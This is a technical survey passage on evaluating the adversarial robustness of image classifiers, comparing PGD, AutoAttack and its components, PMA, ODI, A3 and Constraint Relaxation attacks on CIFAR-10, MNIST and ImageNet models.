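The indicators are a way to judge an attack by its path. One could also judge the model by that path, for instance by treating a smooth, slowly rising loss as a sign of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers in three ways: on clean images, on clean and attacked images with ε = 0.1, and on clean and attacked images with ε = 0.2.

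For each version he recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images. At every step he noted the loss and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if the attack keeps its direction and near 0 if the direction keeps changing. He also noted the first step at which the prediction was wrong. Robust accuracy came from a separate run with three restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
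|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked images, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Attacked images, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so we would expect similar curves even if the loss were a good guide.

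The gradient directions are better evidence. At the first step, their average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at ε = 0.2. The two models are about equally robust at the ε used for this measurement, but the second, whose gradients are less stable, is far more robust at the larger ε. An unsteady path therefore doesn't indicate a weak model, at least on this small network.

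Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong prediction separated the models most clearly. That measure partly repeats the robust accuracy, because the images that survive all 20 steps are the ones counted as robust in that run. It can also differ only slightly between the two adversarially trained models at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies in the table imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive. None of the three models was designed to mask its gradients, so the experiment doesn't test whether any of these measurements would expose a failed attack.

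## Setting up the baseline attack

Most of the faults described so far begin with a setting that someone chose by hand, such as the step size, the number of steps or the loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take these choices away from the evaluator. It runs four attacks with fixed settings in a fixed order:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, takes 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.
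2. APGD then takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a loss called targeted DLR.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust if it survives all four attacks, so the result is the kind of pooled accuracy Goodfellow recommends.

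### APGD and its step-size rule

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few steps, so giving it more steps achieves little. APGD starts with a step size of $\eta = 2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole ε-ball, and halves it when progress stalls. It also carries over a quarter of the previous move:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^k))\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

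APGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a while before it starts to refine. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The best loss so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD didn't halve the step size there.

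After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the step size starts at 16. If the loss rose on 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps, the attack halves the step size to 8. If it also halves the step size at every later checkpoint, the step size is down to 0.125 by step 94. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the number of steps is the only setting left to choose.

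To test the rule, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models. Each attack had five runs of 100 steps. APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss.

Most of the models on which APGD did worse than PGD had masked gradients, and on these PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. On adversarial interpolation, for example, PGD with that step size and the cross-entropy loss left 62.52% robust accuracy, while APGD with the same loss left 69.36%. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 36.45%, so both figures are far too high, and a better step size can't make up for an unsuitable loss.

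### The DLR loss

The margin loss avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 50 multiplies the margin by 50 and changes no prediction. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides out the scale. If $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, then

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}(z,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

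If the logits are $(6, 4, 2)$ and the first class is correct, the margin is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 50 gives $(300, 200, 100)$, which changes the margin to −100 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

The denominator includes the third-largest logit because with $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ the loss would equal −1 at every correctly classified point, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. As defined, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the point correctly and becomes positive once it misclassifies it. The loss can't be used on a two-class model because there is no third logit.

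The targeted version pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{t}(z,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

It averages the third and fourth logits because the simpler denominator would make the loss constant again if the target were the third-ranked class.

AutoAttack tries nine different directions by targeting the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more than five untargeted restarts did on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on sensible adversarial training, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted restarts and 35.93% under the targeted attack. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually better.

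### Square Attack

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's logits and works by random search. It changes the image at random and keeps each change only if the margin loss improves. Each trial requires one forward pass (one run of the classifier).

The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting the colour values in each stripe up or down by the full ε. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are especially sensitive to this pattern. The attack then picks a square at a random position and randomly sets each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε from the original. Almost every colour value therefore stays at one end of its permitted range throughout the search, where successful perturbations tend to lie.

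The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, the first squares are 29 pixels wide. The width is 14 after 50 trials, 7 after 1,000 and 4 after 4,000.

Square Attack compares the loss at points that are far apart instead of estimating the gradient as SPSA does, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. It is still weaker than a good gradient attack on most models, so it is mainly useful for catching cases where gradients fail.

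### How far published claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 58 models from 35 papers, 49 of them deterministic and nine randomised. On 48 of the 49 deterministic models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had claimed. On the other, it was 0.03 points higher than the claimed figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

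Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the claimed figure for 13 of the 49 models, and for eight of those the gap was more than 30 points. The median drop was about 3.9 points. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because some papers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models.

A few rows from their results show why one attack can't replace the four (all figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last row is on MNIST):

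| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Neural level sets | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
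| Adversarial training (MNIST) | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack. On its own, it reduced accuracy below the claimed value on 45 of the 49 models, and it was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack. At worst, FAB was 59 points worse than the best single attack, Square Attack 70 and APGD with cross-entropy loss 89.

k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes, is the clearest case for keeping Square Attack. FAB broke nothing at all on it, and targeted APGD left 32.34%. Even AutoAttack's 18.50% was well above the true value, because a longer run of Square Attack (ten restarts of 10,000 trials) left only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

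The nine randomised models need a modified version of the attack, because their gradients and predictions change from run to run. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step of APGD (expectation over transformation). They also made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They left out FAB because it returns points very close to the class boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer. Measured accuracy fell below the claimed accuracy on all nine models, and by more than 10 points on seven.

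### Which components matter

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, and most models now evaluated use some variant of adversarial training. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each component contributes on such models. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three adversarially trained networks and one k-Winners-Take-All network. They added the attacks one at a time, and also switched random starting points and expectation over transformation on and off.

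The table gives the share of images broken after each attack joins the ensemble, with both extras switched off. The last two columns count forward and backward passes per image, averaged over the test images. (A backward pass is the computation of one gradient.)

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square | Passes, first two attacks | Passes, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
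| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 1,262 | 5,755 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 629 | 1,818 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, adding FAB and Square Attack broke at most one more image in 1,000 and more than quadrupled the number of passes. A sample of 1,000 could miss a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point, but the 2020 study found a similar result on the full test set. On TRADES, robust accuracy was 53.10% after targeted APGD alone and 53.08% after all four attacks. On k-Winners-Take-All, however, Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images.

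Melis and colleagues recommend the two versions of APGD for ordinary robust models and the full ensemble when an evaluator suspects obfuscated gradients. But gradient masking often goes unnoticed, and an evaluator who runs Square Attack only when they suspect it will miss those cases.

Using random starting points changed the final success rate on the three adversarially trained networks by at most 0.2 points, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. This result covers only starts made by adding random noise to the image, so other kinds of starting point could still matter.

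Expectation over transformation made just as little difference, but the experiment hardly tested it. Averaging 20 gradients per step would have multiplied the number of passes APGD makes many times over, yet the average rose only from 196 to 197 on the first network. None of the four models was randomised, so the results on the nine randomised models remain the better guide to randomised defences.

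### A stronger single attack

A single attack would be much cheaper than any ensemble if it came close enough to the same accuracy. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed the probability margin attack (PMA). It keeps the two phases of Margin Decomposition but measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

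$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y \,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) \;+\; p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes away from the true class in any direction that lowers its probability. The second term pushes towards the strongest wrong class. If the true class has a probability of 0.8 and the strongest wrong class has 0.1, the first term has eight times the weight of the second. At the class boundary the weights are equal. The attack therefore shifts weight towards the strongest wrong class as it gets closer to success.

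Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, using one run of 100 steps. Robust accuracy under PMA was within 0.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack on every model, and slightly lower on two. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. Dividing the 100 steps among several restarts weakened the attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 67.72% after a single run and 68.18% after five runs of 20 steps.

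PMA's weakness is that it goes back to using probabilities. If the true class's probability rounds to 1, both terms of the gradient vanish, as they do for the cross-entropy. The 29 models were all adversarially trained, so these tests provide little evidence about very confident models like neural level sets.

Adding targeted APGD covers this gap because the DLR loss ignores the scale of the logits. Xie and colleagues call the combination PMA+. On all 29 models, it lowered accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time. They also pooled PMA with 16 other gradient-based attacks and ran the pool on ten CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy under the pool was less than 0.2 points below accuracy under AutoAttack on nine of the models, and 0.99 points below on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers. For ordinary adversarially trained models, adding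 more gradient attacks of the same general kind therefore lowers measured accuracy very little.

### A million images

Because PMA needs little computation, Xie and colleagues could evaluate models on a much larger set of images. They took a million images from a collection of captioned web images, after removing placeholders, icons and outliers. These images have no class labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the model's prediction. By this measure, the five best ImageNet models on RobustBench kept their prediction on more than 59% of ImageNet test images but on fewer than 19% of the web images.

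The number of images can't explain this gap, although Xie and colleagues describe it as one between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. A random sample of 10,000 images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. When they ran AutoAttack on 10,000 of the web images, robust accuracy was between 16.3% and 17.6%, close to the 16.5% to 18.0% they report for PMA. The more likely cause is that many web images show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the model's predictions on them are uncertain before the attack and easy to change.

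The choice of attack also mattered on these images. PGD with the cross-entropy left one model at 29.46%, where PMA left 17.40%.

### Stopping PGD when it repeats itself

Another way to save computation is to stop an attack that has no chance of succeeding. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up in a loop. Suppose a colour value is at its upper limit of 108 and the step size is 2. If the gradient is negative at 108 and positive at 106, the value moves back and forth between the two. If all the colour values settle into such patterns, the attack alternates between the same images for ever.

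The attack uses no momentum and the model is deterministic, so each step depends only on the current image. If the attack returns to an image it has already visited, every later step will repeat an earlier one that failed, so it can stop without changing the result. To detect repeats with little computation, the program stores a short hash of each perturbation and looks for a match. It also stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, which usually took about three steps on images where the attack succeeded.

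Doldo and colleagues tested cycle detection on 12 models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. It saved 42% to 92% of the steps on ImageNet and 46% to 96% on CIFAR-10. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2%, because the attack rarely repeated itself within the limit. The method doesn't suit APGD or PMA, which change their step sizes during the run.

They argue that this faster PGD is also accurate enough to be the default attack on ImageNet, since fixed-step PGD "typically comes within 1%" of the robust accuracy on RobustBench. The measurements by Xie and colleagues don't support this. The clean accuracies in the two papers agree to within 0.01 points on four ImageNet models, so both groups apparently used the same images:

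| ImageNet model | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | PMA, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.27% | 57.35% | 57.26% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 58.15% | 56.53% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B | 55.34% | 55.03% | 52.82% | 52.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 67.55% | 67.52% | 58.65% | 58.31% |

Robust accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps is 1.7 to 2.4 points higher than under AutoAttack on three of the models and 9.2 points higher on MixedNUTS. The discrepancy may arise because the leaderboard figures do not necessarily cover the same 50,000 images that Doldo and colleagues attacked. In any case, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 0.31 points, while changing the loss and the schedule at 100 steps lowered it by about two points or more.

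Doldo and colleagues also conclude that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than APGD. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, they measured 62.02% robust accuracy with PGD and 69.35% with APGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% on that model using APGD with the same loss, so the newer APGD result looks like a fault in the run or its settings. Cycle detection does reduce the computation a weak attack needs, but it doesn't make the attack stronger.

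### When one attack is enough

The right baseline depends on the kind of defence and on how small a difference matters. Testing stops early for images that an attack breaks, so the pass counts below are for an image that survives every attack. The AutoAttack count includes about 2,700 passes for FAB, derived from the counts that Melis and colleagues report.

| Situation | Attack | Cost per surviving image |
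|---|---|---|
| Tracking a model during training, or testing on a very large dataset | PMA | 100 forward and 100 backward passes |
| Final result for an adversarially trained model that passes the checks for masked gradients | PMA+, or APGD with both losses | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes |
| A new kind of defence, or any sign of masked gradients | AutoAttack | About 9,700 passes, of which 5,000 are forward passes for Square Attack |
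| A randomised model | APGD with untargeted losses and Square Attack, averaging over 20 passes | About 24,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes |

PMA alone is enough if an error of about half a point wouldn't change the conclusion and the model resembles those Xie and colleagues tested it on. That rules out using it alone to rank two defences that are 0.3 points apart.

If a final result doesn't use the full ensemble, Square Attack is still worth running on a random sample of the survivors. If it breaks none of 300, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would break fewer than 1% of all the survivors. This takes 1.5 million forward passes, compared with over 30 million for all the survivors of a 10,000-image test set if the model has 65% robust accuracy. If Square Attack does break any, the gradient attacks have missed some images that can be broken, and the whole ensemble should run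 on every remaining image.

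## Choosing where the attack starts

Melis and colleagues ran attacks with and without random noise added to the pixels at the start, and the noise made almost no difference on adversarially trained models. An evaluator can also choose a starting point for its effect on the logits. Compared with PGD from random noise, these starting points usually lower measured accuracy by about one percentage point, but they lowered it by 33 points on one model with masked gradients.

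### Why random noise makes a weak start

Let $g$ be the gradient of one logit with respect to the pixels. If the model is roughly linear near the image, adding noise $\zeta$ changes that logit by $\sum_j g_j \zeta_j$. The entries of $\zeta$ have random signs, so most of the terms cancel. An attacker who instead moves every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign makes all the terms add up. The typical sizes of the two changes are

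$$\text{random noise: } \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2} \qquad\qquad \text{directed step: } \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

If all $D$ entries of the gradient $g$ have the same magnitude, the directed step changes the logit $\sqrt{3D}$ times as much as a typical random start does, which is 96 times for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Real gradients vary in size across pixels, which lowers the ratio, but random starts that look quite different as images still give nearly the same logits.

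Tashiro and colleagues generated ten starting points for each of 100 images and computed the distance between the logit vectors of every pair, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The average distance was 0.38 for random noise. Two steps of PGD raised it only to 0.43, because PGD pushes every start the same way. The average was 6.41 with their own method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI).

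### ODI: pushing the logits in a random direction

ODI spends the first few steps of each restart moving the logits in a direction chosen at random:

1. Draw a random point in the ε-ball, and a vector $w$ with one entry per class, each uniform between −1 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of logits $w^\top f(x)$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every colour value by a step of size $\eta$ in the direction of that gradient's sign, and clip the result to the ε-ball.
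4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then run an ordinary attack from the point reached.

The next restart uses a new $w$. In symbols, the update is

$$v(x^k, w) = \frac{\nabla_{x^k}\, w^\top f(x^k)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^k}\, w^\top f(x^k)\rVert_2}, \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(v(x^k, w))\big)$$

Dividing by the length of the gradient doesn't affect its sign, so the normalisation makes no difference for the box-shaped ball used here.

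Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. With $w = (-0.6, 0.9, 0.2)$, the initialisation lowers the correct logit and raises the second, much as an attack would. With $w = (0.7, -0.1, 0.5)$, it raises the correct logit, so the attack begins further from success than it would from the original image. The step size is normally ε, so two steps in the same direction can move a colour value from anywhere in its allowed range to the edge of that range.

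To keep the comparison fair, Tashiro and colleagues took the two ODI steps out of the attack's budget. Each attack had 20 restarts and used the margin loss:

| Model | Steps per restart | PGD from random noise | PGD from ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

ODI's number of steps and step size hardly matter. In ten combinations of 2 to 16 steps and various step sizes, the average accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%. The number of restarts matters more, because a single random direction can lead to a poor local maximum. The first ODI restart was sometimes worse than the first restart from random noise.

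ODI can also change how defences rank. On six published CIFAR-10 defences, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.84 to 16.97 points compared with PGD started from random noise. The model ranked first under PGD fell from 61.93% to 57.43%, which put it below the second-ranked model, which fell from 60.77% to 59.93%.

### MultiTargeted restarts

A more direct way to make restarts differ is to give each one a different wrong class to target. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack does this, and AutoAttack's targeted APGD works on the same principle. With true class $y$ and target $t$, the restart maximises $z_t - z_y$ throughout.

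If the logits are linear functions of the pixels throughout the ε-ball, then $z_t - z_y$ is linear too, and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any start. One restart per wrong class $t$ therefore finds an adversarial example if there is one. Gradient ascent on the margin loss can miss it, because that loss is the maximum of several linear functions and can have several local maxima.

Gowal and colleagues checked how often this matters by drawing a million random three-class linear classifiers. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random restarts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach but 92.39% when only one was. Random restarts are therefore less reliable on more robust models, where the attacker can reach fewer classes.

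Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear within the ε-ball. On four of them, extra random restarts soon stopped lowering the accuracy, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class lowered it further than PGD with hundreds of restarts. The MNIST model from Mądry's group has gradients that vary much more from point to point, and on it PGD from random starts did slightly better than MultiTargeted. With 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, PGD left 88.21% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 88.43%.

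This fits poorly with how Tashiro and colleagues explain ODI's small gain on MNIST. They suggest that ODI helps more on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models because those models are less linear. Random starts on the MNIST model may already lead to many different local maxima, in which case ODI would add less.

Results in their appendix also cast doubt on diversity as the main reason ODI works. They used MultiTargeted only to find starting points, then ran ordinary PGD. Robust accuracy was 89.95% on MNIST, 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet, each slightly lower than with ODI. MultiTargeted starts are less varied because they all move away from the true class. Tashiro and colleagues think these starts help PGD because finding them is already part of the attack. When they instead used an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, ODI starts did better, especially on ImageNet.

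### Recording which directions succeed

ODI treats every direction as equally promising on every model. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended models and recorded the vector $w$ behind every success. They then averaged the entry for the true class and the entry for the wrong class that the model ended up predicting. If the direction made no difference, both averages would be about zero. They found three patterns instead:

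| Entry for the true class | Entry for the predicted wrong class | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Most of them |
| Positive | Positive | Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, MMA |
| Positive | Negative | Regularization |

The first pattern is expected, since the attack has to lower the true logit and raise another. In the other two, the successful runs began by raising the true logit. The last model, which Liu and colleagues call "Regularization", is the strangest, because its successful starts also lowered the other logit.

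Liu and colleagues suspect that masked gradients are the cause. Imbalanced gradients would explain the second pattern, because in Ma and colleagues' toy example the direction that succeeded raised both logits at first. A start that ignores the loss can move the input in such a direction, and so can the first phase of Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack.

### The ADI sampling rule

Adaptive direction initialisation (ADI) uses these patterns to choose later starts. The first restart is plain ODI. ADI collects the directions that led to adversarial examples in a set $W$ and keeps only the sign of their sum for each class $c$:

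$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\Big)$$

Later restarts draw a new direction $w$ by three rules:

- The entry for the true class is uniform between −0.5 and 0.1 if its $\kappa$ is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
- One wrong class, chosen at random, gets −0.8 or +0.8 according to its own $\kappa$.
- All other entries are uniform between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

For example, if the successful directions mostly lowered the true class's logit, the new entry averages −0.2 and is negative five times out of six. The remaining entries keep the restarts different from one another.

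Anyone implementing this has to put the classes in a consistent order first, because the true class differs from image to image. In their detailed statistics, Liu and colleagues give the true class its own column and rank the wrong classes by their logits on the unaltered image. ADI also needs enough successes in the first restart, because with only a few, the signs will be mostly due to chance. ACBI, a method by Yang and colleagues, avoids this problem by computing its directions from the model's last layer.

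Liu and colleagues tested the learned signs by reversing them. They compared ADI, ODI and reversed ADI on 11 models, with five restarts of 30 steps. ADI left the lowest accuracy on all 11 and reversed ADI the highest, so the signs do carry information. On seven ordinary adversarially trained models, though, ADI improved on ODI by only 0.10 to 0.18 points. The differences were larger on models with masked gradients:

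| Defence | Reversed ADI | ODI | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

### Dropping the hard images

Most of the images that are still classified correctly after the first few restarts will stay that way through all the others, so an attack that treats all images alike uses most of its steps on images it will never break. Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) combines ADI with a rule for dropping these images. Before each restart, it sorts the images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values, where the true class's score exceeds the others by the most.

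The first restart covers every image, with 25 attack steps after seven steps of initialisation. Each later restart drops another 10% of the images and adds five attack steps, up to a maximum of 50. The sixth restart therefore runs 50 steps on half of the images, and the tenth runs the same number on a tenth. After that, the share of images falls to 6.5% and then 3%.

Liu and colleagues based the rule on five models that they attacked for 2,000 steps per image. After 100 steps, the images on which the attack would eventually succeed were in the top 60% by loss. Later in the run, those it had yet to succeed on were in the top 5%. Early losses are only a rough guide to where the attack will succeed, which is a good reason to drop images gradually. A wrongly dropped image counts as robust, so the rule can make the measured accuracy too high but never too low.

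Liu and colleagues also added the two parts of A3 to existing attacks one at a time. The budget was 500 steps per image:

| Defence | PGD, random noise | ODI | ODI with ADI | With ADI and dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65% | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.29% | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| OAAT | 51.5% | 51.13% | 51.09% | 51.00% |
| Feature scattering | 52.98% | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

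Most of the improvement comes from using logits to choose starts. On RLPE, for instance, ODI accounts for 0.91 of the 1.14 points, the learned directions for 0.09 and the dropping rule for 0.14. An evaluator who doesn't want to implement A3 can get most of the benefit from ODI, which takes a few lines of code.

In the same experiment, MultiTargeted, limited to three target classes, left the feature scattering model with 50.92% robust accuracy, compared with 38.56% for ODI. MultiTargeted always moves away from the true class, whereas the successful starts on this model tended to raise the true class's logit. Aimed starts can therefore miss adversarial examples that starts in random directions find.

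### When the starting point matters

The main experiment covered 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models. PGD and ODI had four restarts of 25 steps, and both used the margin loss, as did A3:

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| Geometry | 60.17% | 59.59% | 59.64% | 59.53% |
| RST | 60.64% | 59.44% | 59.53% | 59.42% |
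| MMA | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% | 34.00% |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

On TRADES, all four attacks give robust accuracies within about one point of each other. On Regularization, PGD alone gives a robust accuracy of 52.77%, although the model has almost none. Changing the start lowers this to 19.73%, with the same loss and almost the same number of steps. AutoAttack lowers it to 1.35% without special starts, because it uses other losses and kinds of search. Choosing the start well is therefore one of several ways to get past masked gradients, but with only four restarts it isn't enough on its own.

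Part of the gap between ODI and A3 in this table comes from A3 using more computation. On TRADES, A3 used 1.78 million gradient computations for the whole test set, while ODI could use at most about 0.9 million.

A3 lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack on average, or ten images in 10,000. Those ten images are real adversarial examples, so the upper bound on robust accuracy is tighter, but the difference would rarely change a conclusion about a defence. ODI alone also did better than AutoAttack on two models, by five images on Geometry and nine on RST.

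Liu and colleagues claim a lower accuracy than AutoAttack "in all cases". That is true of the 47 models in the main experiment, but their appendix has a tie at 29.62%, for an ImageNet network under a different distance measure. (Both attacks also reduce an undefended network to zero.)

The better argument for A3 is that it needs less computation. On average, it used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and between a fifth and a sixth of its backward passes. Much of the reduction in forward passes comes from leaving out Square Attack. On TRADES, AutoAttack made 42 million forward passes, and Square Attack's 5,000 trials on each of the 5,308 surviving images account for about 26.5 million of them. Without a gradient-free component, A3 has no fallback if gradients fail completely.

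On three models with masked gradients, the saving in backward passes shrank to about a third. A3 used 5.3 to 5.5 million gradient computations on each of them, although the published schedule seems to allow only about 2.3 million. Liu and colleagues state that the settings were the same on every model, but given this difference, they may not have been.

### Leaving the ε-ball and coming back

AutoAttack can take days on a large model. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that it took 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor for the two best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Their alternative, the Constraint Relaxation attack, lets the search leave the ε-ball temporarily and then clips it back into the ball, so later steps start from points an ordinary attack might not have reached.

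The attack first runs PGD and uses the model's output to pick the most likely wrong classes. For each of these it restarts from the original image and takes 150 steps towards that class. The steps come in blocks of 30, and each block has half the step size $\alpha$ of the one before. Within a block, the limit on the perturbation changes:

$$\varepsilon' = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \alpha & \text{for the first 10 steps} \\ \varepsilon - \alpha & \text{at the 21st step} \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

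With ε = 8, the first block has $\alpha = 4$. A colour value that starts at 100 can rise to 112 during the first ten steps, and the normal limit of 108 applies for the next ten. At the 21st step the attack pulls the value back to at most 104, a kind of partial restart. In the second block the corresponding limits are 110, 108 and 106. At every step, the program also clips a copy of the image to the real ε-ball and counts a success only if that copy fools the model, so the result is a valid upper bound.

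Pan and colleagues ran Constraint Relaxation on 105 models from RobustBench. It lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, and used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The differences in accuracy were again small. On the best CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 73.71% and Constraint Relaxation reduced it to 73.59%. On the best ImageNet model, Constraint Relaxation did slightly worse, reducing accuracy to 59.70% compared with 59.64% for AutoAttack.

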